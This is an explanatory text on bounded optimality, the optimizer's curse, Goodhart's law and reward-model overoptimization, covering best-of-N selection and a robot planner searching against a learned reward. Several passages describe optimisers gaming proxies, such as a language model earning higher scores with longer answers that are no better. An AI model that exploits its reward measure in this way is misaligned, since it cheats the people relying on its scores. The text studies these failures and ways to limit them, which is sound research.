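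They prove that this problem is NP-hard for resource-rational designs, so no efficient method solves every case, on the standard assumption that P and NP differ. The proof translates any instance of a known hard puzzle into a design problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some of a given collection of three-member sets cover every item exactly once. A quick way to find good designs would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. Settling for good-enough designs does not help in general, because the quality threshold in the problem need not be the maximum.

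Unlike a boundedly optimal program, a perfectly rational one is easy to find. A short program that tries every action in every possible situation is perfectly rational, but it takes far too long to run. The difficult computation can be left to the agent or done in advance by its designer.

Lieder and Griffiths argue that people never have to solve the design problem themselves, because evolution and learning have mostly solved it for them. Rich and colleagues reply that evolution is a kind of randomised search and faces the same limits. But their result concerns the hardest cases. The mail sorter's design problem has a simple structure, so a computer can solve it quickly. Rich and colleagues themselves suggest that the world may be "friendly" enough to present manageable problems.

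The economist Reinhard Selten made a more basic objection. As *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) reports, he wrote that bounded rationality "should not be confused with optimization under cognitive constraints", and he argued that an agent short of time cannot optimise when a problem is unfamiliar. Bounded optimality partly avoids this objection, since the agent only has to run its program. But a designer who does not know which problems will come up cannot calculate V, and so cannot identify the best program.

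It is easier to ask what a particular agent lacks, because this doesn't require identifying the best program. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) measures what the agent lacks as the length of the shortest extra input that would let it reach a required level of performance within a fixed computation budget.

### The assumed environment

In the table for the mail sorter, two programs tied for first place at 0.25. Suppose letters actually arrive every 4 seconds instead of at random within 10. The 5-second procedure on its own then never finishes, so its value is 0, while the sequence that starts with the 2-second procedure scores 0.2. The proof that both programs were optimal is still correct, but only for the arrival times it assumed.

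Environments can also change while the agent is running. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) studies agents that are part of a world much larger than themselves. Such an agent may be too small to learn a fixed optimal solution, and it may do better to keep adjusting an approximate one. Russell and Subramanian had already written that an agent whose program is too small may have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete. Their definition of bounded optimality covers such a program, because it is still in L<sub>M</sub>, but their methods for constructing the best sequence do not.

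Agents built on language models make the environment even harder to specify. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that these agents plan for tools and tasks their designers never modelled. Engineers therefore cannot inspect a fixed policy in advance and have to evaluate the system that generates policies. This is close to Russell and Subramanian's move from evaluating actions to evaluating programs, but their calculation also needs a probability for each environment, and nobody has a list of the tasks users will set.

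### The given performance measure

Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to both the agent and its environment. It defines the designer's problem, and whether it is right falls outside the theory. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) traces the same assumption to Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, in which the designer gives the machine a "fully specified objective".

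A program can therefore be boundedly optimal for the wrong measure. The mail sorter may reject a letter, leaving a person to sort it. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and a misdirected one 0, and the designer has to choose a value for a rejection. Suppose a rejection is worth 0.6 to the post office, because sorting by hand is cheap, but the designer enters 0.1. When letters come so fast that only a network with 50% accuracy can finish in time, the boundedly optimal program uses that network, because its expected value of 0.5 per letter exceeds the 0.1 entered for a rejection. Rejecting every letter would serve the post office better, since each rejection is really worth 0.6.

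*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) starts from the idea that AI systems should follow principles that the people affected would agree to after fair deliberation. Simulating that deliberation for every decision would take too much computation, so the paper proposes using "boundedly optimal" approximations, which trade accuracy against resources, as proxy targets. Even an approximation that makes the best use of limited resources can depart from what people would have agreed to, so the size of that departure needs to be checked separately.

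*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) makes this separation for AI systems that do research. Such a system returns the highest-scoring result it can reach within its budget. One term describes how well the system searches, and another describes how far the score is from true quality. A leaderboard shows only the score, so readers can't tell from it whether a higher place reflects better research or a weakness in the scoring.

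## Why more search or longer lookahead can select worse plans

When an agent compares more plans, the score of the plan it chooses rises or stays the same. The plan's true value may rise more slowly, stop rising or fall, depending on the errors in the scores. Looking further ahead creates a similar problem, because predictions about distant events usually have larger errors.

### The optimizer's curse

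Suppose an agent scores 100 plans. Their true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. On average, the highest score will be about 3.5, but the plan that gets it will have a true value of only about 1.8, because part of its high score comes from a lucky error.

The delivery robot underestimated its trip because it picked the lowest of ten noisy estimates. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

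The disappointment shrinks as the options move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these results for three options whose true values are evenly spaced and whose estimates each have a standard deviation of 1:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
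| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of 1, because of an error in the simulation. Even a decision-maker who nearly always picks the best option should expect some disappointment.

### How much to discount a high score

Let V be a plan's true value, X its error and S = V + X its score, with V and X independent bell curves centred on 0. To find the average V for a given S, write V = kS + R and choose k so that the remainder R is uncorrelated with S. The covariance of V and S is var(V), and the variance of S is var(V) + var(X), so

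k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

For bell curves, uncorrelated means independent, so knowing S gives no information about R. The average V for a given S is therefore kS, where k is the shrinkage factor. In the example, k is 1/2, so a score of 3.5 gives an expected value of about 1.8. If the plans' average value is μ instead of 0, the estimate becomes μ + k(S − μ).

The same factor applies however many plans the agent compares.

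| Plans compared | Average top score | True value of chosen plan | True value of best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The disappointment caused by this kind of noise grows with every row, but the true value of the chosen plan also grows, so more search still helps.

Halving every score would remove the overestimate of the winning plan's value, but it wouldn't change the ranking, so the agent would still choose the same plan. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates this overestimate from regret, the loss from picking the wrong option, and shows that the right correction depends on which one the decision-maker wants to reduce. With 100 plans, halving the scores removes an overestimate of 1.77 but leaves a regret of 2.51 − 1.77 = 0.74.

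Researchers still often skip the correction. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science* and found that all but two estimated a policy's benefit with a method prone to this curse. The method fits a model to data, then uses that model to estimate the policy's effect. A planning agent makes the same mistake if it forecasts the result of its plan with the model it used to choose that plan. *SAGE* (2026) applies the shrinkage factor to a system that repeatedly tests changes to a language model's prompt and keeps the winners. The measured gains compound to 29.4%, but the noise in each test was larger than the spread of true effects, so the correction shrinks each gain more than halfway towards the average.

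### When noise does cause harm

Comparing more plans can make the choice worse if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the agent scores 100 plans without error and finds one worth 2.5. It then adds 100 plans that are just as good on average but whose scores have errors with a standard deviation of 10. The top score is now about 25 and belongs to one of the noisy plans, whose true value is only about 0.25, a tenth of the value of the best plan in the first 100.

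Shrinkage corrects this choice by multiplying the noisy plans' scores by 1/101. A score of 25 becomes 0.25, so the agent keeps the plan worth 2.5. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an example from real data. Of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania, six were among the smallest 3% of schools, four times as many as expected from their share of schools. Small schools have few pupils to average over, so their scores vary more by chance.

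To correct its scores this way, an agent needs to know how widely the true values and errors vary. *Embedded Agency* points out that estimating this often takes too much computation, and that the estimates are reliable only if the possibilities the agent considers include the true one.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can weaken its link with the goal. The optimizer's curse is a case of the regressional form, in which selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a better team than by picking at random, but a worse team than their height suggests.

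In the extremal form, selection moves the agent into unusual situations where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose a robot's true value at speed s is s − 0.05s², and its designer has only seen speeds up to 2. In that range the squared term is never more than 0.2, so "faster is better" fits the data well. But the true value peaks at 5 when the speed is 10 and falls to 0 at 20. A relationship can also change abruptly. For example, wind usually increases with height, but this changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The delivery robot's cobbled yard is another extremal case, because speed and safe delivery went together only on the routes the couriers used.

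The causal form arises when the agent's own actions change the relationship between the proxy and the goal. An engineer may know exactly how windy a site is but overlook that building many windmills there slows the wind. Someone can also act on the measure directly, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a possible case in language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned score may reward length, and a model can then score higher by writing longer answers that are no better.

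The adversarial form involves someone else with different goals. Suppose a café owner wants the delivery robot to pass the café and learns that it relies on travel times reported by the public. The owner reports falsely short times for routes past the café, and the more routes the robot compares, the more likely it is to find one of these. Incentives can have a similar effect. According to a popular story that Manheim and Garrabrant repeat, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. *Embedded Agency* adds that the adversary need not be an outsider, since a rich enough set of options may include some that manipulate the measure.

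*Embedded Agency* suggests that these forms tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial as optimisation gets stronger. A test with little search could then miss the more serious forms. But the order is only a rough guide, because the delivery robot reached the cobbles after considering just three routes.

### Heavy-tailed errors

When a proxy's errors follow a bell curve, stricter selection keeps improving the chosen plan. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that stricter selection can stop improving the plan when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

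Suppose true values follow the same bell curve as before, and the agent picks at random from the plans that score above a threshold. The table compares bell-curve errors with heavy-tailed errors that are always at least 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x³.

| Threshold | Average true value, bell-curve errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.77 |
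| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 10.05 | 0.15 |

With bell-curve errors, a score of 20 most likely combines a true value near 10 with an error near 10, because it is far rarer for either one to reach 20 alone. With heavy-tailed errors, the most likely explanation is one extreme error. The chance of an error above 20 is 1 in 8,000. A true value of 5 would make a plan about 2.4 times as likely to reach the threshold, but only about one plan in 3.5 million has a true value that high. Almost all the plans that reach the threshold are therefore ordinary plans with enormous errors.

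Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value of the selected plans returns to that of a randomly picked plan as the selection threshold rises without limit. Their theorem requires the errors to be independent of the true values and to have a sufficiently heavier tail. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, this is a strong Goodhart effect, because further selection lowers the average true value. Independent errors can't push the average below that of a random pick, though, because a better plan is always at least as likely to pass the threshold.

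Keeping an agent's KL divergence from its normal behaviour small does not necessarily prevent this. Suppose the agent behaves normally 99% of the time and picks a plan whose error exceeds 1,000 the other 1%. With the errors in the table, this raises its average score by about 15, but the divergence is only about 0.15. If it instead picks a plan whose error exceeds a million once in 100,000 times, the score rises by the same amount and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. The true value does not improve in either case.

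Errors that depend on the true value can do harm even if they are light-tailed and average zero. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which plans worth between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, while all other plans are scored exactly. Very high scores come almost entirely from the badly measured plans. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the plans that pass it approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because plans worth nearly 1 are the most likely of the badly measured plans to pass. If the badly measured plans were instead those worth between −2 and −1, the average would approach −1, which is worse than choosing at random.

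Whether errors are heavy-tailed in practice is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two models trained to predict human preferences and found mostly light tails. However, they think the errors probably depend on the true value.

### Lookahead pathology in game trees

Chess programs have generally played better as faster computers let them search deeper. Many use minimax search, which estimates the value of positions several moves ahead and works backwards, assuming that each player chooses their best move. In the early 1980s, however, researchers including Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied artificial games in which deeper minimax searches led to worse decisions, an effect called lookahead pathology.

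A small calculation shows how longer lookahead can select worse plans. Suppose the heuristic labels each position a win or a loss and is wrong 10% of the time, independently across positions. The agent is in a truly lost position, so the opponent has a winning reply to every move. If the agent applies the heuristic directly to this position, it has a 10% chance of error. If it looks two moves ahead, the chance of error depends on how many winning replies the opponent has.

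| Choices per move | No lookahead | Two moves ahead, one winning reply to each move | Two moves ahead, every reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 17% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 33% | Almost 0% |

Suppose the agent has two moves, and the opponent has two replies to each, one of which wins for the opponent. The search misjudges a move if it mislabels the winning reply and labels the other correctly. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Misjudging either move makes the position look won for the agent, so the search misjudges the position with probability 1 − 0.91² ≈ 0.17. If both replies to a move win, the search misjudges that move only if it mislabels both, which has a probability of 0.01.

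A higher branching factor makes pathology more likely because it gives the search more chances to find a false win. Similarity between nearby positions makes it less likely, because the opponent then tends to have several winning replies and one wrong label does little damage. A heuristic with few distinct values increases the risk because it treats a clear win and a doubtful one alike. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports that Nau and colleagues reached the same conclusion about these three factors in 2010. Nau and colleagues also found that pathology was not widespread in real games, though it appeared in parts of chess and in some versions of the board game Kalah.

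### More simulations in Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, which contributed to the success of the Go program AlphaGo, builds its tree one position at a time. Its most common version, UCT, chooses which move to explore next by adding a bonus for rarely tried moves to each move's average result so far:

average result + c · √(log(visits to the position) / visits to the move).

A larger exploration constant c in UCT spreads the search more evenly across moves. Unlike minimax, UCT scores a move by the average value of the positions explored after it, including positions that a good opponent would never allow.

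Nguyen and Ramanujan tested UCT on artificial games in which every position is a win or a loss. When a player has a winning move, each other move is a blunder with a fixed probability, which they call the critical rate. At a critical rate of 1, only one move wins.

Averaging works badly in such games. With two choices per move and a critical rate of 1, every position directly after the right move is a win and every position directly after the wrong one is a loss, so the share of wins differs by 100 percentage points. This difference halves with each further level and is about 3 points by the sixth. If the search explores evenly, most of its positions lie in the deepest levels, where the two moves have almost the same share of wins. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that, at a critical rate of 1 and with a large enough c, UCT gets worse with more search even if it evaluates every position perfectly.

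They then ran UCT on 500 games, each 50 moves deep, for each combination of settings, with between 10 and 100,000 search steps. They based the simulated heuristics on Stockfish's evaluations of chess positions. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions at every setting. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many choices per move and a large c, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax search showed similar pathology at critical rates of 0.7 or more. The heuristics had many distinct values, so a fine-grained heuristic does not always prevent pathology.

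These results don't mean that UCT fails in real games. Between 40% and 50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled had a critical rate above 0.9, but the rate varies between positions in chess, whereas it is constant in their games. UCT also showed few signs of pathology in the artificial games from the 1980s, though these had to be small enough to fit in memory. Earlier work proved that UCT eventually finds the best move, but this can take an extremely long time. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting performance against the amount of search before relying on UCT in a new domain.

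### Planning with a learned model

A chess program has the exact rules of the game, but many agents have to learn a model of their environment from data. With a learned model, a longer horizon covers more of a plan's consequences but relies on less accurate predictions.

Suppose the true advantage of action A over action B is 0 at step one, 2 at step two, 1 at step three and 0.5 at step four. The model's errors in predicting these differences are independent, with standard deviations of 1, 1, 2 and 4.

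| Horizon | True advantage counted | Standard deviation of total error | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 92% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 89% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 77% |

The best horizon here is two steps, even though the later steps also favour A. A more accurate model would make a longer horizon worthwhile.

The optimizer's curse adds to the problem. The number of possible plans multiplies with every extra step, so a longer horizon gives the agent more chances to find one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. Nan Jiang and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that a longer horizon increases the number of policies that could turn out to look best, much as extra parameters let a statistical model fit more patterns. With little data, the agent can then overfit by choosing a policy that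 suits the errors in its model. A horizon shorter than the one that matters to the user can therefore produce a better policy.

*HaM-World* (2026) tests the effect of lookahead length on simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged cheetah run. The agent uses a trained model to evaluate 128 action sequences, uses the best 16 to guide the next batch, and repeats this six times. It carries out only the first action before planning again. The experiment changed only the horizon, normally six steps, without retraining the model.

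| Task | Score at 6 steps | Best score (horizon) | Score at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 |
| Running cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 |
| Reaching a target with an arm | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, scores were lower on three of the four tasks than at 6 steps, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The model's prediction error also grew steeply. On the finger task, it rose from 0.72 after 3 steps to 11.55 after 20.

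Model error may not explain the whole decline. Longer sequences leave more actions to choose, but the number of sequences stayed the same, so the search may have become less thorough. The size of the prediction error also doesn't reliably predict how much the score drops. At 20 steps, the error was larger on the reaching task than on the finger task, yet the score fell by 16% on the reaching task and 86% on the finger task. The small gains at 12 and 14 steps may be partly luck, since picking the best of several measured horizons is subject to the optimizer's curse.

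If every score is within ε of the true value, the chosen plan is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the agent can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best plan by at most ε. *HaM-World* compared two models on the same 600 situations, with 64 candidate plans in each. The model with smaller score errors picked the best plan 33% of the time, compared with 15% for the other.

### The danger of looking only one step ahead

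A very short horizon can be worse than a flawed long one. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that always takes the step with the best immediate score can miss an arbitrarily large reward. Suppose one of two doors has a slightly higher immediate score but leads to an empty room, while the other leads to a prize of M. The agent picks the higher-scoring door and gets nothing, however large M is.

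An agent that keeps several partial plans can still miss the best one if it ranks them by immediate scores. Beam search, for example, keeps a fixed number of partial plans at each step. If it keeps five, it will discard the door to the prize when five doors to empty rooms have higher immediate scores. Wang and colleagues prove that looking one step ahead is enough to find the best plan in some environments where every agent guided only by immediate scores gets nothing. But one step is not always enough, since the prize could be behind a second door.

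Wang and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that require following links in a database of facts. When the model chose links one at a time, its accuracy fell quickly as questions required more links. Beam search helped only a little, but accuracy fell more slowly with lookahead. All three methods did equally well when the researchers forced the model to start with a correct link, and all three failed when it had to start with a misleading one. This is good evidence that the methods differed mainly in their first choice.

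These results are compatible with the decline at 20 steps in *HaM-World*. Wang and colleagues' proofs assume the lookahead agent knows the true effects of its actions, and their experiments gave it a part of the database guaranteed to contain a correct path. The *HaM-World* agent had to predict the effects of its actions, and each prediction relied on the one before.

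## Measuring what search does to a reward learned from people

People can often recognise good behaviour in a robot or a chatbot even when they can't write a formula for it. Designers therefore train a reward model, a network that learns to score behaviour from people's choices between pairs of examples. The reward model is a proxy, so searching harder for high scores may give worse results on the true objective. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how much worse the results got on simulated robots, using ideas from earlier work on language models.

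### Best-of-N selection and the gold reward model

Designers commonly train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers A to B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>).

If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted chance that a person chooses A over B is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as likely as possible. Designers usually hold back some pairs to measure the reward model's held-out accuracy, which is how often it agrees with the person's choice on those pairs.

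The simplest way to search against a reward model is best-of-N selection. The agent draws N candidates from a base policy, its ordinary behaviour, and returns the one with the highest score. An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible outputs:

| Output | How often the base policy produces it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
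| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If someone draws two different outputs at random, the better one has the higher score about 92% of the time, because C rarely appears. C is the worst output but has the highest score, so best-of-N returns it whenever it is among the candidates. The average true quality is 0.74 with one candidate, 0.84 with four, 0.76 with 16 and 0.54 with 64.

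In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this kind of rise and fall in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every response would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy models. They then selected responses by the proxy and scored them with the gold model. For best-of-N, the gain in gold reward followed

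R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is at most about ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 10 for 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

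Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size ranked responses little better than chance. Adding a penalty on KL divergence to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the gold reward reached at a given divergence.

### A robot planner that searches against a learned reward

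Bakshi and Bose studied a planner called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). It starts from a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour, and repeats these steps:

1. Work out what the cloned policy would do over the next 20 time steps.
2. Make 256 variations of this plan by adding random noise to the actions.
3. Simulate each variation and add up the scores that the reward model gives it.
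4. Average the variations, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
5. Carry out the first action of the average, then plan again.

The weight on a plan with total score Ĵ is proportional to e<sup>Ĵ/λ</sup>, where the temperature λ sets the strength of the search. If three plans score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 3 gives them weights of 45%, 32% and 23%. A temperature of 0.01 gives almost all the weight to the first plan, which amounts to best-of-N selection among plans. Bakshi and Bose call these two settings gentle and hard search. At a very high temperature, the weights are nearly equal and the scores have almost no influence.

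The tasks included two simulated walkers (a cheetah and a hopper) and a robot arm that had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. For each walker, the reward model learned from 2,000 pairs of clips labelled by crowd workers. For the arm, most labels came from a simulated teacher that ranked 86–88% of pairs correctly. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred pairs without being told which clip was better, and could answer "can't tell".

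The simulator's own reward served as the true objective. In the main experiments, the planner also used the simulator to predict the effects of its actions, so a faulty model of motion could not have caused a poor result.

### What harder search did

The table gives the average true return, the total reward over an episode. The last column shows hard search with a perfect scorer, which uses the true reward.

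| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With the human labels, hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, although the cloned policy opened it in all 10 runs. The arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. With the synthetic labels, the arm sometimes stopped in a corner of the workspace that the reward model scored highly but that was not in the training data.

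Planning with the true reward shows how much of the loss comes from the reward model. On the drawer task, the same planner beat the cloned policy when given the true reward, so the loss clearly came from the learned reward. The hopper result is less clear because hard search did badly even with the true reward. The hopper often fell over before the episode ended, and a planner that looks only 20 steps ahead can fail to foresee a fall.

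Search helped in some cases. On the window task, hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels. On the drawer task, 2,000 synthetic labels were enough for hard search to get a higher return than gentle search (948 versus 899). The same number was not enough on the plate task, where the return fell from 977 with gentle search to 319 with hard search.

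As in the language-model experiments, the change in true return within each task roughly followed a curve of the form ad − bd², where d is the square root of the KL divergence of the planner's weights from equal weights. On the walkers, true return rose until d was about 1 and then fell. With 500 labels, true return fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks and rose throughout on the window task.

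The problem also appeared when the planner used a learned model of motion, and when the reward model scored camera images instead of exact positions. With images, the planner opened the drawer in one run out of ten under hard search.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The reward model trained on human labels had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, but did the worst under hard search. The drawer model trained on 500 synthetic labels had an accuracy of 88%, but when Bakshi and Bose had it score the planner's 256 proposals, its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns.

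The check can also make a learned reward look less accurate than it is on the planner's proposals. On the hopper's labelled data, the learned and true rewards for single steps had a correlation of only 0.08, but the learned and true returns of the planner's proposals had a correlation of 0.66.

This is possible because the two tests use different comparisons. The labelled arm clips came from episodes with widely varying amounts of noise, so one clip was often clearly better. The planner chooses among variations of a single plan that start from the same position, where the differences may be much subtler.

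The "can't tell" answers support this explanation. Of the 300 human-labelled pairs, 55 were too close for the person to judge. When Bakshi and Bose labelled all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they removed 55 random pairs. When they removed the 55 close pairs instead, it never opened the drawer, even though every remaining label was correct. The planner needed labels for the pairs that the person found hardest to judge, and held-out accuracy on the decided pairs doesn't cover those.

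### How much of a scored gain the planner can rely on

Bakshi and Bose also derive a limit on the difference between the true gain from search and the gain in score. Suppose the planner has N proposed plans. Plan i has true return J<sub>i</sub> and score Ĵ<sub>i</sub>, so its error is e<sub>i</sub> = Ĵ<sub>i</sub> − J<sub>i</sub>. The planner gives it probability p<sub>i</sub>, and its weight is w<sub>i</sub> = Np<sub>i</sub>. Every weight is 1 with no search, so a plan with w<sub>i</sub> = 3 gets three times the weight it would have without search.

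The true gain is the change in average true return when the planner moves from equal weights to its chosen weights:

true gain = average of (w<sub>i</sub> − 1)J<sub>i</sub>.

The scored gain has the same form, with Ĵ<sub>i</sub> in place of J<sub>i</sub>. Subtracting one from the other gives

scored gain − true gain = average of (w<sub>i</sub> − 1)e<sub>i</sub>.

The values of w<sub>i</sub> − 1 average zero, so adding the same error to every plan changes nothing, and each e<sub>i</sub> can be replaced by its difference from the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. Therefore

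|true gain − scored gain| ≤ σ<sub>e</sub> × s.

Here σ<sub>e</sub> is the error spread, the standard deviation of the errors across the proposals. The distance moved, s, is the square root of the chi-squared divergence from equal weights:

χ² = average of (w<sub>i</sub> − 1)², and s = √χ².

If the planner spreads its weight equally over the best k of N plans, s = √(N/k − 1). For the single best of 256 plans, s is about 16.

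If the error spread is at most σ, the true gain is at least the scored gain minus σs. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5.

| Where the planner puts its weight | Distance moved | Scored gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Best quarter | 1.73 | 1.27 | 0.41 |
| Best tenth | 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
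| Single best of 256 | 16 | 2.8 | −5.2 |
| Chi-squared rule | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.53 |

The chi-squared rule in the last row gives the highest guarantee that any set of weights can achieve. It sets

w<sub>i</sub> = max(0, (Ĵ<sub>i</sub> − c)/λ),

where c is chosen so that the weights average 1. A plan's weight grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds c, whereas standard MPPI weights grow exponentially with the score. The chi-squared rule moves the same distance as choosing the best quarter but gets a higher scored gain.

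The planner can search harder by lowering λ, and it should stop when λs = σ. It can calculate s from its own weights, so it needs an outside estimate only for σ.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also shows that the scored gain is at most s times the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is at least as large as that standard deviation, subtracting σs from the scored gain leaves zero or less, so no search is justified and the planner should keep equal weights. When the true returns are on the same scale as the scores, a guaranteed gain is possible only if scores and true returns are positively correlated across the proposals.

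These guarantees cover the worst case. The −5.2 in the table assumes that nearly all the error falls on the highest-scoring plan. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, there would still be an average gain. When Bakshi and Bose gave the chi-squared rule the true error spread, it did not lose at any of the 2,042 states they tested. Standard hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but its loss at the worst state was between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations. A planner that chooses at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

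The theorem also doesn't cover some failures that occur over a whole episode. On the plate task, the choices among plans had a net benefit over the episode, and the loss came from the planner's 20-step horizon.

### Comparing the fixes

The stopping rule requires an estimate of the error spread. The disagreement among several trained reward models underestimated this spread by a factor of up to 2.8, because models trained on the same labels share mistakes.

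Bakshi and Bose instead took 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and checked how many the reward model ranked correctly. They use the correct share, c, to estimate the correlation between scores and true returns as ρ = sin(π(c − ½)), and set σ to √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores. With 75 correct pairs, ρ is 0.71 and the planner searches moderately, while with 50 or fewer it does not search.

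| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, no fix | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Average score of five models minus their disagreement | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Chi-squared weights on the average of five models | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Chi-squared weights, automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
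| Chi-squared weights, 100 calibration pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Calibration was the safest fix, but it was better at preventing severe failures than at making planning worthwhile. The arm succeeded in every calibrated run on the drawer and plate tasks, but calibrated search beat the cloned policy only on the hopper. With the human labels, the method avoided failure by not searching, and its return of 852 was below the cloned policy's 898 because averaging noisy plans lowers the return slightly.

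Subtracting the models' disagreement helped on the drawer task with synthetic labels but hardly at all with human labels. Bakshi and Bose explain the improvement with synthetic labels by extremal Goodhart, since the models' predictions differ on unfamiliar states. They explain the much weaker effect with human labels by the optimizer's curse, since the models' predictions are similar for the overrated plans.

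The calibration in the table used true returns to rank the 100 pairs, but these would not be available for a real robot. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked the pairs instead, the planner searched too hard and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With a second person's rankings, the planner searched very little and succeeded in every run. Both people had called about 70% of the pairs ties, and correcting for this restored the first person's result to 10 out of 10. If the reward model and the person checking it make the same mistake, calibration cannot detect it.

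Labelling the planner's own behaviour did more to make search useful. Bakshi and Bose used half of a 500-label budget for the drawer task on episodes the planner had produced. Hard search then reached a return of 834, compared with 504 when all the labels came from the original data. Subtracting the models' disagreement as well raised the return to 975, which was higher than the cloned policy's and about the same as with 2,000 labels from the original data.

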